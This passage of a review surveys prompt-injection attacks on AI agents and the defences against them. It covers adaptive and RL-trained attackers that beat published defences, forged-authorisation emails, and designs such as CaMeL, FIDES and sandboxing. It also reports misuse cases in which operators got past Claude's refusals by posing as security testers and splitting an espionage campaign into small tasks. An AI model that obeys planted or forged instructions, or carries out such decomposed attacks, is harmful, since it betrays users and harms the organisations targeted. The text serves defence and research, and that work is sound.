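| Meta SecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |

The researchers tested the other four defences on the kinds of task their developers had used. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for texts that came closer to success. The attacking model succeeded every time against StruQ, usually by imitating a message from the system, and every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective prompt. Under attack with Data Sentinel in place, the target model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy,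 about as well as with no defence.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacking model had no description of how MELON worked. Once the researchers provided one, the attacking model wrote texts instructing the agent to take the harmful action only when it was not summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

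Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta SecAlign gives essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. That is a little harsh, because the search needed a median of 37 attempts to break it, compared with 14 for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built on. A company that notices repeated attacks could use that delay. Some defences also seemed to help a stronger model. On GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, although results varied considerably between runs and the rate with Protect AI's detector was 81%. The search also had access to the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger sending an email usually doesn't. But MELON and PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack and still failed against the search in most scenarios, so a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test is very weak evidence of security.

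### Retraining on a developer's own attacks

Developers can generate new attacks themselves and train the model to resist them. In 2025, Google described doing this for Gemini, and OpenAI for its ChatGPT Atlas browser. This method is much like adversarial training for image classifiers, except that a language model has to write the attacks.

He and colleagues studied attacking models that learn by reinforcement. For each target, the attacking model writes a group of texts, and each text gets a reward *r* of 1 if it hijacks the agent and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes a text more or less likely according to

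*A* = (*r* − *μ*)/*s*,

where *μ* and *s* are the group's mean and standard deviation. If two texts out of eight succeed, *μ* is 0.25 and *s* is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The attacking model therefore quickly learns to repeat whatever has worked. It may find one good trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and then produce thousands of versions of it.

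To see whether this matters for defence, He and colleagues ran two such attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on more tasks and produced a larger collection of successful attacks. They then trained two small models on each collection, either by imitating correct behaviour or by reinforcement learning, and tested the trained models against three kinds of attack they had not seen. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best.

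| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 12.5% (5 of 40) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement | 25.0% (10 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6 of 40) | 20.0% (8 of 40) |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but in two of those three the difference was only one or two tasks. On Llama-8B, the collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. The sizes differed substantially only on Qwen3-4B, at 7,132 and 4,282, where each collection produced the better defence once. The 40 tasks were also not typical, because the researchers chose ones on which simple attacks had already worked against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, according to Help Net Security's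 *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*. The experiment shows that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it doesn't establish that a larger collection usually makes the defence worse.

Lack of variety is a plausible explanation. Both programs reward variety but measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their program could satisfy the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a similar case, in which training on extra attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

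He and colleagues' own system, PIPETTE, rewards new tactics instead of new wording. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and the software builds a list of recurring tactics from the descriptions. Each new attack then gets a score, *E*, between 0 and 1 for how well the listed tactics explain it, and an extra reward of

*r* × (1 − *E*).

A successful attack earns an extra 0.1 if the list mostly explains it (*E* = 0.9) and an extra 0.8 if the list explains little of it (*E* = 0.2). The software updates the list regularly, so a new tactic soon stops earning the extra reward.

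PIPETTE also changes the agent's training, teaching it to check that each planned action serves the user's request and giving feedback on individual tokens. A token gets a higher reward if it is more likely when the model has been told to ignore the injection than when it has been told to obey it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole task, which doesn't show which step went wrong, and an agent can learn to give up whenever a document looks suspicious. Imitation can be even more damaging. It cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40% to about 16%, so some of that model's resistance to attack may have come from doing less.

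PIPETTE's attack program collected more attacks than either of the others, and training on them gave the best defence in all four setups. So a large collection does no harm if it is varied, though the experiment doesn't separate the effects of variety and size. With the full system, attackers who revised their texts over about 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against each of three models. Without PIPETTE's training, they succeeded on up to 92.5% against gpt-oss-20b. The models still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

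These attackers were weak, however, because they used texts from a model with only 4 billion parameters that had no information about how PIPETTE worked. Results for Meta SecAlign show how much the attacker matters. Attacks on it succeeded at most 12.5% of the time in He and colleagues' test, over 60% when Wang and colleagues used an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning, and 96% in Nasr and colleagues' search. The tests used different tasks and model sizes, so they aren't directly comparable, but the 10% success rate of attacks on PIPETTE could rise a lot with a better attacker.

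### One per cent, a hundred times

Attack success rates are easy to misread, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. To keep the total risk below 1% over 100 attempts, a developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.01%. Participants in the second public contest achieved a rate of 0.5% per attempt against Claude Opus 4.5, which would give about a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

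Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the formula can also overestimate the risk when some targets are harder than others. If an agent always fails in 1% of scenarios and never fails in the rest, its average failure rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 100.

For this reason, a test should measure results after many attempts instead of calculating them from a single one. *AutoPI* found that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 0.34% per attempt would have produced this result. When the researchers restricted the attacker to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model held out in only 36% of scenarios. The unrestricted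 attacker could have used the same technique but had apparently not explored it fully, so even a test with 150 adaptive attempts can underestimate the risk.

Developers also publish attack success rates in the system cards for new models. To interpret these rates, a reader needs to know how many attempts the attacker had and whether detectors and other safeguards were on. A rate measured with the developer's safeguards on may not apply to another company's agent that uses the same model without them.

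### Requests that look legitimate

The defences so far assume that an injection is an instruction hidden in data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this assumption will hold for fewer and fewer attacks. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The request is ordinary, and the agent should act on it only if the approval is real, but the email looks the same either way.

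Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. A patient's test result may properly go to their doctor but not to their employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker can then succeed by falsifying one of these factors, for example by forging the sender or inventing the user's consent. Agent data injection, in which an attacker forges facts instead of giving orders, exploits the same weakness.

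One test of detectors used 4,200 generated pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the user or a company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of Prompt Guard had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless email, so guessing gives 0.5.

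The detectors saw only the emails, not the user's request, so they could not tell whether a claimed authorisation was real. The result shows that scanning the text alone can't settle this kind of case, but it provides little evidence about how well the detectors catch the crude injections they were built for.

Training with SecAlign did not help either. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. The SecAlign-trained version replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim raised the rates by only a few percentage points, so both models' main failure was ignoring the limits of the user's request.

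For a stronger attack, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant that used the same model. The user had not authorised any replies. In each scenario, Claude could try up to 45 emails and revise them after seeing the results. The attacker got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common tactic was to include a forged earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. The assistant had correctly identified the original claims as the sender's, but it treated the forged message as the user's own words. Emails written for this assistant also worked on others, with success rates of 63.3% for GPT-5.4 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

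#### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer a short proof. Consider two situations in which the agent receives exactly the same information. In one, the department head approved the refund and the agent should pay. In the other, an attacker invented the approval and it should not. Because the agent can't tell the situations apart, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. Its error rates are then

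*p* (paying the attacker) + (1 − *p*) (refusing the honest request) = 1.

If an agent cannot tell an attacker's payment request from an honest one and pays 30% of the time, it pays 30% of the attackers and refuses 70% of the honest requests. The two rates always add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more. Training cannot change this while the agent has the same information.

The proof is sound, but it depends on such indistinguishable pairs existing and doesn't show how common they are. It also treats both errors as equally bad. A company may be willing to refuse many honest refund requests to avoid one large fraud, especially if refusing only means that an employee reviews the request.

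The email experiment's 96.7% result makes it look like stronger support for the argument than it is, because an assistant with access to the user's sent mail could have checked whether the user had really written the quoted message. The researchers had also told the assistant to act without asking the user. A software-enforced rule against sending anything when the user has asked only for a summary would have stopped every one of these attacks. It would also block a reply that the user really had authorised in an earlier message, which is the trade-off the proof describes, but that drawback seems small here.

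A further test, without an attacker, also suggests that clear rules help. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do a task it was allowed to do and to write to someone outside the organisation, which it was not allowed to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message only 6% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and zero for the other two.

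#### Checking claims outside the email

The proof no longer applies to the two situations if outside verification gives the agent different information in each. If the company records refund approvals in a database that the sender can't edit, the agent can look up the approval instead of believing the email, then pay the honest request and refuse the false one. This also avoids a drawback of systems such as CaMeL, which keeps outside text from changing the agent's plan and may therefore ignore a genuine approval that arrives by email.

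Each check covers only certain claims. A cryptographic signature can prove which account sent a message, but not the message's claim that an important client will leave unless the assistant replies today. Asking the user covers many more claims but takes up the time the agent was meant to save. A user who sees only the agent's explanation may also approve a false claim, as with the forged maintainer comments. The most practical approach is to require an independent record for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as payments, and to accept some mistakes on the rest.

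## Limiting what a deceived agent can do, 2023 to today

Ordinary software carries out an agent's actions, so developers who expect a stranger's text to sometimes fool the model can use that software to limit the damage. This approach doesn't require a model that resists every attack, but it makes the agent less flexible, and someone has to decide in advance what the agent may do.

### Two models instead of one

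Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the assistant works like this:

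1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name, such as VAR1, without showing the privileged model what it contains.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's mail, the instruction can fool only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything. The privileged model may see the quarantined model's output only if software can check it first, for example when the output must be one of a few fixed categories.

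Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that shows outside text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model finds the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return the attacker's own address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though the privileged model has seen no malicious text.

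### A plan written before reading anything

The DeepMind researchers' system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds labels to the data. The privileged model writes the whole plan in advance as a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to send the plumber's invoice to their accountant at the address in her last email. A stranger has sent a message that imitates one from the accountant, with a false address and an instruction to forward the user's bank statements.

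1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a program that finds the invoice, finds the accountant's last email, extracts an address from it and sends the invoice there.
2. The interpreter runs the searches. It labels the results as outside data and stores them where the privileged model can't see them.
3. The quarantined model reads the stranger's message. The instruction to forward bank statements has no effect, because this model has no tools and no line of the program forwards anything else.
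4. The quarantined model does return the false address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. The program reaches the call that sends the invoice. The policy allows this call only if the recipient is a known, trusted address, so the interpreter blocks it or asks the user to approve it.

The policy would also stop the message if the accountant really had changed her address. If the address were already on the user's trusted list, the interpreter would send the invoice without asking.

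In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without CaMeL. They divided the tools in each of AgentDojo's simulated settings among two to four specialised agents and added a manager agent to delegate the work. The table shows the share of 949 test cases in which the attack succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
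| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers set no policies on tool calls, so the improvement comes only from committing to a plan in advance. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, probably more because AgentDojo's attacks are old than because the model is secure. CaMeL should be more useful against attackers who adapt, because the model that writes the plan never reads their text, however persuasive it is.

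The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the way agents pass work to each other. In one demonstration, a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent returns the records, which contain a planted instruction to email them to an outsider. A manager agent then puts the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner follows the planted instruction. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but outside data became part of a trusted request when the manager passed it on. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data between agents separately.

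#### The cost in completed tasks

Security of this kind makes agents less able to complete tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks involving industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share by another 3.2 points on average.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports a larger loss on AgentDojo. In its test, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. Four of the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues used completed 73% to 89% of those tasks without a defence. The comparison is rough because SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code and the two tests may have used different models.

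Most failures in the AssetOpsBench and multi-agent tests happened because the agent committed to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes it needed an extra step that became apparent only after a tool replied. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned something similar, and the manager's program continued as normal. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's reply in advance, so the researchers had to add it to every tool's description.

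No fixed plan can cover a request like "deal with the requests in my manager's email", because the right actions depend on the email. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on tasks that require more adjustment along the way. With every defence that used GPT-4o, the agent completed far fewer tasks than the same model did without a defence.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control, an older method in computer security, labels data by origin and secrecy and blocks actions that would mix the labels in forbidden ways. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES on this principle at Microsoft. One part of each label records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and

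readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read a contract, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a spreadsheet, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES then applies two rules before a tool call. The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision. It may send data only to people allowed to read it. The second rule alone would not stop a stranger from triggering an email, but it limits what the email could reveal.

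In an ordinary agent, a single untrusted email makes everything that follows untrusted, so the first rule would block most later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text under a name, as in Willison's design, while the planner still sees trusted data. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planner choose each step after seeing the previous result. FIDES can also show the planner a very small amount of untrusted information. Suppose the user asks the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if any of the last three emails requests one. A quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the details and pass them to the calendar, without seeing them itself. A single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, but a stranger can still cause a "yes" by requesting a meeting.

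Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo without these restricted answers, using GPT-4o. There were 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its rules switched off, and none on FIDES with the rules on. The rules also stopped every attack when applied to an ordinary agent, so the reason to hide text is to let the agent complete more tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column shows the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

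| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules | Steps depend on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Many of the banking failures were by design, because the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the first rule forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the names of stored data. Switching to a stronger model, o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

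The finding of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their text. The result shows that the software enforces its rules reliably, but not how well people would label real data.

These designs also use more computing power. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The token overhead was 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version, which sends the planner the full history at every step.

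### Attacks that change only the data

Fixed plans and labels don't guarantee that a value is true. Suppose the stranger sends a fake invoice that appears to be from the plumber but lists the stranger's own bank details. The assistant finds it and sends it to the right accountant, as the user asked, and the accountant pays the stranger. Kim and colleagues treat malicious data as a separate kind of attack from planted instructions, citing false values in financial transactions as an example. Agent data injection, in which an attacker forges facts, works the same way.

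A policy can reduce the danger by requiring trusted values where they matter most. In FIDES, a policy can allow the text of a message to come from the web but require the recipient to come from the user. The same rule applied to bank details would stop the false payment, but it would also stop every payment to a new supplier unless the company could verify the details separately. The contextual-integrity argument concerns this difficulty, in which an honest request and a false one look the same.

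An attacker can also influence which part of a plan the agent follows. A program for browsing the web may contain a step that closes any cookie banner it finds, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* showed that a fake banner could trigger such a step. The researchers used additional models to check the screen, but these struggled to tell fake banners from real ones without also interfering with harmless tasks. Another attack altered the screen's pixels and got past even the strictest checks.

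Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a failure, because the attacker can only choose among steps already in the plan. This limits the attacker, but how much protection it gives depends on the plan. The attacker can do harm if the plan includes a choice between paying a bill and rejecting it, but not if the only choice is between two ways to display a summary.

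### Permissions, patterns and a rule of thumb

*Progent* (2025) takes a simpler approach than tracking all data. It checks an ordinary agent's tool calls against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. For the invoice task, a rule might allow the agent only to search the mail and send one message to the accountant. Developers write general rules, and a language model can add narrower ones based on the user's request.

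With Progent, the agent can still plan as it goes. In SecureClaw's test, an agent using Progent completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, about twice as many as one using CaMeL, but 24 of the 629 attacks succeeded. Progent can also have a language model revise the rules after seeing a tool's result. This helps when the agent discovers that it needs another tool, but an attacker can try to deceive that model too.

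Someone has to write and maintain these rules. Willison, who has worked in security for two decades, admits that he struggles to configure permissions on Amazon's cloud service, and he doubts that ordinary users will manage better. A company can write one set of rules for an agent that only handles refunds, but writing rules for a personal assistant is much harder because its users want different things from it every day.

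*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) therefore recommends building agents for particular jobs and restricting each one to suit its job. The simplest pattern lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions without seeing the results. Another gives each document to a separate model that can return only a restricted answer, so one malicious CV can't change how the agent rates the other applicants. The paper also includes the two-model pattern and a plan fixed in advance. It applies its patterns to ten kinds of agent, from a simple assistant for operating a computer to a software engineer. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models.

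A quicker check uses three properties that Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to find a secret and send it out. Meta published a similar "Agents Rule of Two" that October, as Willison (2025) reported in *New prompt injection papers*. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, its actions should require human approval or another reliable check.

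The email assistant has all three. Removing its ability to send mail may not be enough, because data can leak in less obvious ways. Willison warned in 2023 that displaying an image from an attacker's web address could leak private data, and EchoLeak used this method two years later. The rule also offers little protection against harm other than leaks. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete public web pages may have only two of the properties, but a stranger could still get it to delete those pages.

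### Security compared with an undeceived agent

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same software checking its calls, but whose model never follows instructions in outside text. The comparison replaces a rule against all disclosure, which useful assistants would break because they disclose information on purpose.

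Consider two runs in which the attacker sends the same messages but the user's secrets differ, *s*₁ in one and *s*₂ in the other. If the attacker sees different results, the agent has leaked the difference between *s*₁ and *s*₂. The agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets,

the agent leaks (*s*₁, *s*₂) ⇒ the reference agent leaks (*s*₁, *s*₂).

The attacker may need to send the reference agent a different message to produce the same leak. For example, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who gets the calendar with a planted instruction could have gotten it with an ordinary meeting request, so the definition allows the leak. If the planted instruction also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant doesn't meet the definition, because no message would make the reference agent reveal the code.

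Dongol's main theorem concerns a "fence", a rule by which the software withdraws tools from the agent. The agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the fence takes effect when the agent first reads outside text and permanently withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call. The proof assumes that each planted instruction causes a single call, that the user's secrets don't affect when the model follows planted instructions, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

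This defense has to withdraw the agent's tools before the agent reads any outside text. Withdrawing them after it has read an email but before it looks up a secret is too late, because its memory may already contain other secrets. An assistant that has to reply to an email after reading it therefore can't use this defense. Because the reference agent loses the same tools, the definition doesn't penalize this limitation, and even software that blocked every call would satisfy it.

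An agent can also meet the definition despite a serious leak. Suppose the reference agent lets anyone guess a six-digit code and tells them whether they were right. A wrong guess rules out only one of a million codes, while a planted instruction might make the agent being tested reveal the whole code. That agent still passes, because for any two codes, some guess to the reference agent would tell them apart. Dongol offers a stricter version of the definition that excludes this case.

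Dongol also analysed 25 small example agents. One leaked secret information despite labels like CaMeL's. Its plan sent a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, so the choice of number revealed the information even though neither number was itself secret. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to prevent this, but Dongol did not model it.

A computer program checked the proofs, so the main uncertainty is how well the formal model of an agent matches real agents. The formal model excludes attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, such as deleting a mailbox. It also excludes poisoned tools, systems of several agents, and tools whose replies depend on what the agent sends them. The largest exclusion is agents whose language model chooses each tool call as it goes, which is how ordinary email assistants work.

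### Sandboxes and approval prompts

Older security measures can be used with existing agents. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job needs, and a sandbox is an isolated environment meant to contain the program's effects. A sandboxed coding agent might be allowed to change one project's files but not to read the owner's passwords or contact unknown websites. Sandboxing an email assistant protects the computer but does little to protect the mailbox, because the assistant needs access to the mail.

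*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used agents that run on their owners' computers: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Several of the agents' protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents put trusted and untrusted text in the same model input. They also enforced file-access limits at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, although operating systems normally keep such controls separate. Pirch and colleagues think established techniques could fix many of these faults, but they found that running the agents safely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

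Approval prompts are a common last defence, but they depend on people reading them. In 2023 Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Direct evidence about agents is still scarce, but researchers have studied similar prompts. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of more than 25 million browser warnings found that users clicked through about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malware and phishing, but 70% of its warnings about insecure connections. People do heed some warnings, so developers have reason to save prompts for unusual and serious actions.

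The wording of the approval prompt matters too. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the "send" tool for a reply she has read, but the model first obeys a planted instruction and uses her approval to send private data. If she approves the exact message instead, the software can send only that message. Even then, she may approve a harmful action if the agent gives her a false reason for it, as in the attack with forged maintainer comments.

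Sandboxes can reduce the number of permission prompts, because the agent can work freely where it can't do much harm. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut these prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code.

These ordinary measures are the most visible in products in 2026. By default, Claude Code and Gemini CLI ask before running commands. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex runs commands inside a sandbox without asking, and requests approval only to go beyond the project folder or use the network. Nvidia's NemoClaw puts an existing agent inside a restricted environment, and Docker sells a sandbox that works with many agents. Unlike CaMeL, none of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested keeps outside text away from the model that plans.

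## People who use agents for crime and espionage, 2023 to today

Fixed plans, sandboxes and approval prompts protect users from strangers, but they do little when the user is the attacker.

In 2023, concern about misuse centred on what a chatbot might tell someone. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to break into a company's network still has to find a way in, run the tools, interpret the results and sort through the stolen data themselves. An agent can do all of this, and copies of it can attack many companies at once, so one person can run an operation that used to need a team.

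This also changes which targets are worth attacking. An attack pays if

*p*·*V* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the attacker would gain and *C* is the cost of trying. A 2% chance of extorting $50,000 is worth $1,000 on average. That is too little for a week of a skilled hacker's time, but plenty if an agent can make the attempt for $100. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic argues that autonomy has this effect: it lowers the attacker's costs and leaves the gains about the same, so targets that were once too small become worthwhile.

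### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic measurement of how agents respond to malicious users. It has 110 tasks written by hand in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, with four versions of each task. In one task, the user asks the agent to find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. The search and email tools are simulated, so the agent's actions have no real-world effect.

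A program checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the email asks for a passport. The agent gets partial credit for completing part of a task, so the harm score reflects both willingness and competence. Competence matters because some jailbreaks make a model less capable. Each task has a harmless version, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate, which shows how well the agent does similar work when it has no reason to refuse.

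The researchers tested models with plain requests and with a single jailbreak template, which they had adapted slightly from one for chatbots.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Refused | Harm score, jailbreak | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |

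The jailbreak did not make the agents noticeably worse at the tasks. Jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82% on harmless versions. A system prompt that encouraged refusal cut GPT-4o's score under the jailbreak to 9.5%, although the researchers had not tuned the jailbreak template to overcome that prompt. The same prompt made almost no difference to Mistral Large 2. It would also do little to stop criminals who build their own agents, because they write the system prompt.

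AgentHarm's tasks are fairly easy, and its simulated tools make them even easier, so the scores are better evidence of whether an agent will help a criminal than of how much damage the agent could do.

Later studies used different set-ups, so their results aren't directly comparable with those in the table. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no harmful agent tasks at first, but each refused more than 90% after researchers added a separate step for reasoning about safety and an explicit option to refuse. GPT-4o had refused nearly half of AgentHarm's plain requests, so its initial failure to refuse any tasks in this study was probably due largely to the set-up.

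*SEAM* (November 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its overall conclusion, given in its title, is that such agents recognise the harm and commit it anyway. Among the models tested, however, closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI had low rates of harm. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 took the harmful action in none of its runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 3.6%. They completed 78.4% and 83.6% of the harmless versions of the tasks, so they weren't simply refusing everything. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol's harmful rate fell to 0.2%, but it failed to finish 94.7% of the harmful runs and 74.7% of the harmless ones. *SEAM* rightly doesn't count this drop as extra safety.

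### Extortion with a coding agent

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations in several countries and extort them. Anthropic called the operation GTG-2002. According to Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot*, the targets included at least 17 organisations in healthcare, emergency services, government and religion. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen records instead of encrypting the victims' files, and some demands reached half a million dollars.

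Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that one person could now do what had once taken a team, and that Claude was executing the operation "end-to-end" (reported in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*). Three months later, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop" in that operation. Both can be true if the person gave the directions and Claude carried them out, but the difference shows how loosely people use words like "autonomous" for these attacks.

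Anthropic closed the accounts, built a classifier for this kind of activity and added a new detection method, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025). Anthropic also reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills had been selling ransomware written with AI.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The next case was more automated. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. In outline, the campaign worked like this:

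1. The operators chose a target and told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing the target's defences.
2. Their software split the attack into small tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked like ordinary security work, and no agent saw the whole plan.
3. The agents mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and tested ways in. In one example this took one to four hours, after which an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.
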